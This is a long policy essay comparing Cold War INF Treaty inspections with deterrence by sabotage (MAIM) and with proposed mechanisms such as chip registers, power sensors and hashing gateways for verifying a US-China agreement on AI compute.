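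Inspectors at SS-25 bases used neutron detectors to distinguish the SS-25, which carried one warhead, from the SS-20, which carried three. If a reading differed from the agreed benchmark by more than 50 percent, the host had to open the canister, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. This second, more decisive test took place before anyone made an accusation, which reduced the risk of a false alarm.

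The United States had no comparable plant, but for reciprocity it opened a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II to Soviet inspectors. The inspectors at first used a tape measure and a measuring rod.

These measures could not rule out a hidden missile, as the CIA's deputy director admitted to senators in the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*. Short-notice inspections covered only sites that the host had declared, so the Americans would have had to find a secret base with satellites or spies.

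### What kept the inspectors honest

The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, contained many rules that made spying harder. Each side could strike individuals off the other's list of inspectors. Escorts examined the visitors' equipment and could impound anything unrelated to the treaty. Between visits, the equipment stayed in a store that neither side could open alone. The host chose the transport and the route. During most inspections, visitors had to ask an escort to take photographs for them, with an instant camera that made a copy for each side. They could look only into spaces big enough to hold a banned item. An American nurse at Votkinsk recalled that 30 people lived on about 2.5 acres, had to ask a full day ahead for permission to leave, and were often refused.

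Other rules made it harder to invent a violation. An inspector and an escort both signed each measurement, and both sides signed the final report, to which the host could add written comments. If the inspectors couldn't identify an object, the escort photographed it, and the report included the unresolved question and the host's explanation. An inspector could still lie, but the host had signed and kept a record that could contradict the lie.

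Each government had a further reason to behave, because equal rights allowed it to keep inspectors in the other country. If one side had harassed inspectors or made false accusations, the other could have done the same. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Magna, Utah, and that the American commanders often flew there to hear about problems.

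No inspector's pay depended on what an inspection found. Colonel George Connell, one of the American commanders at Votkinsk, told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical", but his pay gave him no reason to invent a violation and little reason to search hard for one. The inspectors' motive to search came from working for the country that a hidden missile would threaten, which also made them less likely to collude than a neutral monitor would be. Both governments used all 60 of their short-notice inspections in the first three years, so there is no sign that either let its rights lapse.

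Each side also had satellites, so an idle or bribed inspector could not be sure that a false report would match the satellite images. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a 1988 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that on-site inspection had to be a mainstay of the treaty for political reasons, after years of claims that earlier treaties were impossible to verify. That is partly right, but inspection also had a practical use, because satellites could not show what was inside a canister at Votkinsk.

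The treaty also set up a Special Verification Commission to handle disputes and practical problems, which met 26 times in 13 years. The worst dispute over portal monitoring came in March 1990, when Soviet officials would not let the Americans use CargoScan, a large X-ray scanner, on a railcar carrying a missile because they had not agreed that the scanner was ready. The Americans watched the railcar for eight days, until the Soviets took it away unscanned and sent out two more. The Soviets let the American commander have the first canister opened. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and by the end of the month the scanner was running, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts. It probably helped that the Americans could fall back on opening canisters, a cruder check, while the two sides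 argued about the scanner.

### How politics ended the inspections

The INF inspections ended on schedule in May 2001. Negotiators had limited them to 13 years because experts expected the missiles to be nearly obsolete by then, but the ban on the missiles had no end date. The United States no longer had a right to send inspectors when it later accused Russia of breaking the ban with a new cruise missile, the 9M729.

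The United States said it had given Russia the names of companies involved and the coordinates of test flights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). Russia denied violating the treaty. Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019. Inspections might not have settled the dispute, because it was about how far the missile could fly, which inspectors could not determine by measuring the missile.

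New START, a separate treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, also included inspections. According to *Sometimes Humanity Gets it Right*, an opinion piece by Ritter, a former inspector, Russia suspended them in August 2022, complaining that the United States demanded access to Russian sites while denying Russia access to American ones. Reciprocity had helped to sustain the INF inspections, and Russia used its alleged absence to justify stopping these. Russia suspended its participation in the whole treaty in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and the inspections never resumed.

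New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

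When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Vladimir Putin joined them for a three-way declaration. The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Their main nuclear statement, that nobody can win a nuclear war, repeats one that Reagan and Gorbachev made in 1985. The INF Treaty followed in 1987, but only because both governments then negotiated the details.

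### Missiles, models and chips

The deletion of an AI model is harder to verify than the destruction of a missile, because an inspector who watches a company delete one copy can't tell whether others remain. A model's movement is also harder to monitor, because a company can send it over a cable, whereas anything banned at Votkinsk had to leave by road or rail.

Inspectors can count AI chips, as they counted missiles, and a large cluster is hard to hide because it needs a building and a lot of power. An AI agreement could therefore borrow the exchanged lists, the baseline count and the short-notice visits. But neither country is going to give up its AI chips, which have many civilian uses, so finding them would not prove a violation. Inspectors would have to learn what the chips were being used for, which brings back the trade-off between transparency and security.

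The SS-25 is the most useful precedent here because it was a legal missile that looked like a banned one. American inspectors told the two apart by measuring the length of a stage or counting neutrons, which revealed little else about the missile. An AI agreement would need a similarly narrow measurement that distinguishes a forbidden training run from permitted work without exposing the model.

Negotiators can write that tool into a treaty before it exists. Glitman recalled that the INF Treaty's negotiators did this with the X-ray scanner. But the scanner came into full use only in March 1990, almost two years after the treaty took effect. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a follower that cheats needs at most a year to catch up, so a similar delay could let it win before the inspectors were ready.

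Neither Trump nor Xi has shown a wish to limit AI comparable to Gorbachev's wish to cut missiles. Gorbachev wanted the treaty as a step towards much deeper cuts, and he accepted that the Soviet Union would lose more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet position on verification became a symbol of growing trust. That trust helped the two sides go further, but Gorbachev had wanted a deal before it developed.

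### China's record with inspectors

China has never been party to bilateral inspections like these. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that China has long resisted American efforts to bring it into formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones. The argument has some force. The side with the smaller arsenal has more to lose from inspections, because inspectors who learn where its weapons are may also learn how to destroy them. If Chinese leaders believe that they are behind in computing power, they may reason the same way about AI. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, expects mutual transparency about nuclear weapons to be hard to achieve soon and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects.

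China does accept inspectors from international organisations. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since received hundreds of inspections, many at ordinary chemical plants and others at places where Japan's army abandoned chemical weapons. Since the late 1980s it has also let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect civilian nuclear sites from a list that China draws up, but never its nuclear weapons.

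In 1993 American officials insisted that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China agreed to a search in a Saudi port, with American advisers present. The searchers found none of the chemicals, but the American government refused to apologise. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that a country can submit to inspection, prove its accuser wrong and receive nothing in return.

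China may find AI inspections by an international body easier to accept than inspections by American officers, since most large data centres are civilian. But the nuclear arrangement would be a poor model, because a government that chooses which sites to list can leave out the one inspectors most need to see.

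## Deterrence that relies on spying on rival AI projects

Governments that refuse each other's inspectors can still spy on each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence that relies on such spying. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, the United States and China would each watch the other's most advanced AI projects and threaten to disable any that looked like a bid for dominance. They present MAIM both as a prediction of how great powers will behave and as a policy for making that behavior less dangerous.

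### From superintelligence to sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the argument when they answered critics. It runs roughly like this:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could quickly design weapons that its rivals couldn't counter, and might even overcome their nuclear deterrents. If it lost control of the system, every country would be in danger.
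2. Rivals couldn't trust a promise not to use this power, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They would be able to find the project and disrupt it. Frontier AI requires huge data centres that are hard to hide or bury, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.
4. They would therefore disrupt a project that came too close, starting with covert sabotage and moving up, if that failed, to open cyberattacks, physical attacks and wider hostilities.
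5. A government that foresees all this won't make the bid.

The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still retaliate. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that a nuclear attack is a clear event to respond to. MAIM has no such event and calls for action before the danger arrives, based on a judgement about where a project is heading. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

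Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives rough odds for the prediction, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone built superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China would then set American AI back by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that America would back down. Multiplying these yields about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show that a prediction can be unlikely even when each step it depends on is likely.

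The claim that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence is especially doubtful. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, James Fearon argues that even very capable AI could not give a state high confidence of destroying a well-hidden nuclear force. But in the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on leaders' beliefs about the technology than on the facts. A government that wrongly expected to be disarmed might still attack.

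### What each side has to see

For MAIM to work, a government has to distinguish a dangerous project from data centres that merely run chatbots, early enough to act. It also has to see what its sabotage achieved, or it won't know whether to stop or escalate. And its rival has to understand what would provoke an attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues place the danger point at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with no human involvement, each generation building the next. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, says the original paper didn't define its red line precisely. Hendrycks later gave the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he expected to take months and to be noticeable from outside.

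Some of the relevant signals are much easier to see than others.

| Signal | What outsiders can learn | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Location, size and whether they are running | What the computers are doing |
| Power and cooling | Roughly how much computing a site can support | Whether it trains new models or serves customers |
| Chip purchases | Rough totals from sales and customs records | Smuggled chips, and where each chip went |
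| Released models and papers | What the published models can do | What the unreleased ones can do |
| Algorithms | Little without a spy or a leak | How much computing the next advance requires |
| Internal use of models | Very little without a spy or a leak | Whether AI is already doing the research |

A recursion is an internal use of models, so the activity that MAIM most needs to detect is among the hardest to see.

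Jason Ross Arnold develops this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. His main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American developers did on comparable models. DeepSeek attributed the lower cost partly to better algorithms, which counting its buildings and chips would not have revealed. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said that R1 had surprised them.

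Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that agencies would have to watch many laboratories, each with several sites. Arnold also thinks the difficulty would differ between the two sides, with American laboratories easier to infiltrate and Chinese ones revealing more by publishing their models.

### Huawei's Horinger site, seen from above

In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, and the site record, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), explain how the group did this from commercial satellite images and public documents:

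1. The researchers identified and counted the cooling units at each building. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling indicates how much power the computers can use. One group of buildings had so few cooling towers that it probably held no powerful AI chips. Four other buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
2. They looked for signs of life. Coloured ghosts around the fans in an image meant that the fans were turning, and vapour above a cooling tower also suggested activity. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running.
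3. They assumed that about 76 percent of the racks were occupied, a figure reported for the wider Horinger area. That left 170 megawatts in use.
4. They worked out which chips Huawei had probably installed from estimates of its sales, allowing four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
5. They converted these into a common unit, the output of one Nvidia H100 chip. A 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, and the whole site came to 81,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much.

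Epoch gives a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger. If the figure for Colossus 2 were exact, Horinger would have between 3 and 12 percent of its capacity. Horinger is far smaller anywhere in that range, but the 7 percent figure is imprecise. If the racks were full, that alone would raise the estimate by about a third.

The photographs supplied only part of this information. The occupancy rate came from a published report, and the chip types from sales estimates. Epoch expected the fourth building to open in December partly because a local government had announced the completion of its paperwork. A government that wanted to mislead foreign analysts could stop publishing this kind of information or falsify it. Epoch's public timeline for the site also has no entry between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026. Intelligence agencies should do better because they can take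 more pictures, intercept messages and recruit employees, although their pictures would also show only the outside of the building.

One site is also weak evidence of a country's total capacity. Epoch found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. But in July, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.ai had finished a site with nearly six times Horinger's power capacity and had switched on part of it. The two accounts could both be right if the part in operation is small. Published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

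Estimates of chip purchases are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The gap between those figures is larger than the total computing power of Colossus 2.

Even perfect figures for computing power wouldn't show how good the models are. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and Delaney thought the two countries were probably only months apart in AI capabilities, and Everlyn and colleagues put China at the frontier of the model race in September 2026. But an American analyst who looked only at Horinger might conclude that China was years behind.

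### How mistakes undermine deterrence

If a government expects its rival's spies to miss a secret project, the threat of sabotage won't deter it. Under MAIM, a false alarm could also lead to an attack on a harmless project. Arnold imagines American analysts noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud service.

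A simple calculation shows how easily this could happen. Let D be what a state loses if its rival succeeds in a bid for dominance, C the cost of attacking, including retaliation, and p the chance that the rival really is making a bid. If an attack would certainly stop the project, it is worthwhile when pD > C, or

p > C/D.

Suppose D is 100 and C is 5, so that the state attacks whenever it thinks the chance of a real bid is above 5 percent. Suppose also that only 20 of every 1,000 suspicious projects are real bids, and that the state's spies raise the alarm over 90 percent of the real ones and 10 percent of the rest. They raise 18 true alarms and 98 false ones. A project that triggers an alarm has only about a 16 percent chance of being a real bid, but that is well above 5 percent, so the state attacks. About 84 percent of its attacks hit innocent projects.

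These numbers are invented, but the formula shows a tension in MAIM. The theory rests on the assumption that losing the race would be catastrophic, which makes D very large. The larger D is, the weaker the evidence a state needs before it attacks.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project, since developers can restore an earlier copy of the model. If an attack had only a one-in-four chance of stopping the bid, the threshold in the example would rise to 20 percent, and the state would ignore the alarm. That is safer, but a threat with such low odds of working also does less to deter a government that expects to gain world dominance.

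A government might also strike first because it thinks its rival, misled by a false alarm, is about to attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in a commentary for the research organisation RAND, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Spying can also speed up the race. An agent who can measure a laboratory's progress may also be able to steal its methods. Better security would prevent the theft, but it would also block monitoring and protect the project from sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney accordingly lists forgoing the strongest cybersecurity among the policies that supporters of MAIM might favour. Under MAIM, each country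 would therefore leave its most valuable AI work exposed to its main rival, without the limits that a treaty puts on inspectors.

### The replies, and a larger role for verification

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened government might attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a government that has prepared attacks and announced that it will carry them out has more to lose by ignoring an alarm, and less time to find out whether it is true.

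Proponents of this kind of deterrence say that, in most projections, recursive self-improvement would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. Some critics expect it to take days or weeks. In that case, no realistic improvement in spying would make a red line against recursive self-improvement workable.

They also deny that deterrence requires precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the victim of such an attack knows it has happened and only the response is uncertain. With AI, the state making the threat may not know whether anything has happened at all. MIRI and Delaney add that a country could approach a recursion in small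 steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja's most important answer is that spying is only a first step. The original paper had said that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI called this circular, because the threat isn't credible enough to win inspections unless states can already tell when a rival has crossed the line, and they need inspections to tell. By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja were describing MAIM as a way to delay superintelligence for some years, until states could move to a more verifiable arrangement. This claim is more modest and more plausible, but it makes the theory's success depend on states agreeing to be monitored. It also means that the early years, when states would have only their spies, are the most dangerous.

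MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept that better transparency could support earlier lines. Satellites are much better at finding large data centres than at detecting a recursion. But Colossus 2 in the United States would already exceed any limit low enough to stop Horinger in China from growing. The United States would have to give up far more than China, and has shown no sign of wanting to.

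Some researchers at RAND would drop the threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that justifies a war. Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI, gather better intelligence, and make their own systems harder to destroy, partly by hiding and dispersing them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. A country that could survive an attack would have less reason to strike first. But if both countries hide their data centres, neither will get the better intelligence Mazarr wants.

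### Agencies that judge alone

An intelligence agency writes its findings in secret, whereas at Votkinsk an American inspector and a Soviet escort both signed each measurement. Under MAIM, the accused government might learn of the findings only when its data centre failed. Even if it heard the accusation, it could disprove the claim only by revealing the work it wanted to protect, and the agency could not publish its evidence without endangering its sources.

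The greater risk is that such an agency will exaggerate the threat. It is unlikely to be idle or to collude with the country it watches. Everyone would blame it for missing a rival's superintelligence, but a false alarm might never be discovered, because sabotage would destroy the project and nobody could then show that it had been harmless. Reporting a serious threat also helps to justify larger budgets for the agency and the forces that would respond. Hendrycks and Khoja present it as reassuring that spies and cyber commands need little excuse to target a rival's AI. This makes them more likely to take AI seriously, but it is no reason to expect them to be cautious.

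The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a good test of this worry. The Soviet Union surged ahead in long-range missile tests in the summer of 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Bird (2013), in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, notes that American intelligence had few well-placed human sources in the Soviet Union. A former CIA analyst recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986) that U-2 spy planes took useful photographs but could not cover enough territory to establish the size of the missile force.

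According to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, the Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, predicted in November 1959 that the Soviets would have 185 of these missiles on launchers by mid-1961 and 640 by mid-1963. The article says the armed services exploited the scare to win larger budgets, and calls Walsh the worst offender. Another article on the site says that when the Soviets paused their missile tests because of technical trouble, the Air Force took the pause as a sign that full production had begun.

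Satellite photographs settled the question. Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, studied images from the Corona satellites in January 1961, and by February he was saying there was no evidence of a large Soviet build-up, according to Military Wiki. That September the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), since published by the State Department, made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. Walsh's forecast had been at least seven times too high. A later estimate, also published by the State Department, put the number at 105 to 120 in October 1963, about a fifth or a sixth of what Walsh had predicted for that summer.

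The budget motive fits this pattern, since the service that would buy many of the new American missiles produced an alarming forecast. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the joint estimate of all the agencies in 1959 was also far too high, at 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft talking paper, says that the estimates contributed to the scare but did not cause it, and blames the shock of Soviet successes in missiles and space. The CIA was judging its own work, but its explanation is reasonable. The Soviets also boasted about missiles they didn't have and were in no hurry to correct the mistake. President Eisenhower had evidence from the U-2 that the boasts were false, but he kept it secret for security reasons and could not convince the public.

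Rivalry among the agencies at least let policymakers know that the experts disagreed. An internal CIA history (1975) dates the agency's dispute with the Air Force over the size and pace of the Soviet programme to the estimates of late 1959. But the rivalry did not guarantee that the better analysis would win. Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, says that the military services' opinions often took precedence over the CIA's in the early years.

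The DeepSeek surprise shows that agencies can also miss progress. But when they exaggerated in 1959, the United States had time to discover the mistake. Almost two years passed between Walsh's forecast and the September 1961 estimate, and in the meantime the mistake cost money and added to the arms race. A government following MAIM might have acted before the mistake was discovered. Corona could also settle the argument because the launchers for the early Soviet missiles were large and easy to spot from above, whereas no satellite can photograph an AI system doing research.

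## Plans for checking a US-China agreement on AI development

Finding out what a data centre is computing usually requires putting instruments or people inside it, which requires the owner's consent. Two papers explain how the United States and China could use that kind of access to check an agreement on AI development: *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, most of them at RAND. The two countries have no such agreement yet, and some of the equipment the papers describe exists only as a design or a prototype.

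### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose that states confidentially declare their large data centres and the work they do there. A state could then cheat in four ways. It could lie about a piece of work, honestly declare forbidden work and hope nobody notices, run undeclared work in a declared data centre, or use an undeclared data centre. It would probably choose the method inspectors are least likely to catch, so Baker and colleagues judge a set of checks by its weakest part.

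They propose six layers of verification. Each layer should be able to catch all four kinds of cheating by itself, so that the others still work if one fails.

1. Security features in AI chips. The chips keep signed records of the programs, data and models they run. This gives the most exact picture, but only if the chips' owner can't tamper with the features.
2. Network taps. Separate devices copy a random sample of the data that passes between chips, and a secure computer compares it with the declared work.
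3. Analogue sensors. Meters record the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals, which inspectors use to estimate how much computing took place. They also re-run parts of the declared work on trusted machines to check that it is genuine.
4. Whistleblower programmes. Staff get a protected way to tell inspectors about violations, and perhaps a reward.
5. Interviews. Inspectors question staff, who may struggle to keep a false story consistent.
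6. National intelligence. Each country goes on using its own spies and intercepts, which don't require the other's consent.

All three technical layers need more development, chip security most of all. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security rating. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. Technicians could add taps and sensors to existing chips, but these infer a chip's activity from outside, which leaves a larger margin of error.

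The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner. Frontier models involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 contributors to Gemini. But a state could limit a secret project to a few loyal people and watch them closely. It will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

The layers are also less independent than they look. A small, loyal team would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, and the taps and sensors may rely on the same trusted machines to analyse their data.

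Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how feasible various measures were and how long they would take to prepare.

| Measure | Feasibility | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, with counts by inspectors | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Accounting for all the computing done | Medium | Under 1 year |
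| Joint monitoring of data centre entrances | High | Under 2 years |
| Recognising work from its power use | High | Under 2 years |
| Re-running parts of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors that monitor AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

The measures that are fastest to set up mostly need physical access rather than new technology. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that access and technology can often replace each other, so an agreement reached in a hurry could begin with inspectors, cameras and changes to the network cables.

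Scher and Thiergart estimated that a government that made verification a priority could have basic verification methods in months and sturdier ones in a few years. Actual progress has been slower. Two years after their estimates, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) found no earlier experiment that checked declared work against recordings of its power use, and tested the idea on a single chip.

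### Following a cap on training compute

The easiest rule to check with either blueprint is a limit on the size of training runs. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have a coalition led by the United States and China impose such a limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the two countries agree that nobody may use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model. Leading developers already use more than that, but this figure keeps the arithmetic simple.

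An operator declares a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, registers the chips' owner and location, and logs everything they do. For a training run, the log must include the data, the settings and saved copies of the unfinished model, so that someone else could repeat any part of the run.

In a chip count, inspectors compare the serial numbers of randomly chosen chips with the register. If 1,000 of the 100,000 registered chips were missing, inspectors who checked 300 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Cameras and guards at the exits make it harder to move chips between visits. American inspectors watched the factory gate at Votkinsk in a similar way.

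**Compute accounting.** Inspectors next work out how much computing the chips could have done, and subtract the work they have verified. If each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40 percent of its capacity for 30 days, the total is

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP.

If the verified records cover 95 percent of the data centre's computing in a month, about 5 × 10^24 FLOP remain unexplained. That is half the cap, so two months' gaps together would be just large enough to hide a forbidden run. To keep a whole year's unexplained computing below the cap, even at this one data centre, the inspectors would have to account for more than 99.2 percent of the computing done there.

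The 40 percent utilization figure matters even more than the gap in the records. If the chips ran at 50 percent of capacity instead, they did another 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP that month, five times the original gap. Inspectors therefore can't rely on the operator's report of utilization. Power sensors give an independent estimate, but Baker and colleagues warn that such estimates are imprecise and suit agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing.

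Inspectors then test whether the declared work is genuine by re-running random parts of it on trusted machines. They can also look for undeclared work. Kimpson clamped a probe around the power supply of an Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned the pattern of permitted work (answering users' requests and sitting idle) and flagged anything different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

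That is a very good result for one chip running a small model, but it would be hard to use at scale. At the same rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. The test's single false alarm is too little evidence to establish the rate, and inspectors could ignore alarms that didn't appear on many chips at once. But someone still has to show that the method works across a data centre.

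Kimpson also found that the method depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor raises constant alarms, which alert them to the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to ignore training and raise no alarm. Testing the monitor on known training work exposes some of these failures, but not all.

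Scher and Thiergart suggest avoiding much of this accounting by dividing the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger flow of data that a big training run normally needs. Inspectors would check the cables without having to see any code. The limits might block permitted work on images and video, and better methods for training across slow connections could defeat them. These limits still look like the best technical option for an agreement that had to start soon, because existing equipment can impose them.

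### When the numbers don't match

Suppose the inspectors cannot explain 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The operator replies that its chips repeated some calculations to save memory, a common practice called recomputation. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which a company declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP but its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25, a difference as large as the one the inspectors found. A cheating operator could therefore give the same explanation as an honest one.

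Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond in steps. Inspectors could ask for clarification, investigate the disputed work, and apply more intrusive checks only to that part of the data centre. If doubts remained, they could demand a temporary pause of some chips or impose a partial penalty. In this case, re-running parts of the declared training would show how much recomputation it really needed. Similarly, the INF inspectors could open a canister as a second test if the neutron readings looked wrong.

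*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, explains why the two countries should agree on these steps in advance. A failed check might mean cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the inspectors' software. False alarms will soon destroy the agreement if a government treats every failure as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let a cheat blame the equipment. Cankaya wants a procedure that reliably ends by attributing the problem to error or malice, but asks other experts what that procedure should be.

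Probably no procedure could always distinguish cheating from an ordinary fault, because a skilled cheat would try to leave the same evidence as a fault. The two sides could agree on a yearly limit for unexplained faults. A cheat might get away with one suspicious fault, but would find it harder to hide months of training that way.

Even when a violation is proven, it may be unclear whether the government ordered it or a company broke the rule without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory, so that a government that failed to report one would look complicit. This requirement would give governments a stronger reason to report than the incident channel does, because inspectors might find the violation anyway.

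### Equipment that both sides can trust

An American sensor in a Chinese data centre could be a spying device, and a sensor that China supplied could give false readings. Baker and colleagues would start by having the two countries design the sensors jointly. Both countries would use the same simple, published design and examine it together, and the host country would watch the devices being made and assembled.

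The host would then scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample, while the inspecting country checked another sample for tampering. As with the chip count, taking apart 300 devices would probably reveal at least one altered device if 1 percent of them were altered. Random inspection is therefore better at preventing widespread cheating than at catching a single altered device, which might be enough to steal a valuable secret.

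Limits on what leaves the site help with that problem. For analysis that needs sensitive data, Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster" of computers that the inspecting country supplies and operates, so that it can trust the results. The host country controls the room and everything that leaves it, which might be only the word "pass" or "fail".

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, developed a design in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. It places a gateway on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway works roughly like this:

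1. It computes a hash of the data passing through. A hash is a short code that works like a fingerprint: any change to the data changes the code, but the code doesn't reveal the data.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The operator keeps the data.
3. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the operator can check that nothing else is leaking out.
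4. Later, the inspectors choose hashes at random. The operator has to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where computers check it against the declared work.

The operator can't change its account at that stage, because the data would no longer match the hash. The inspectors don't have to check every record. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

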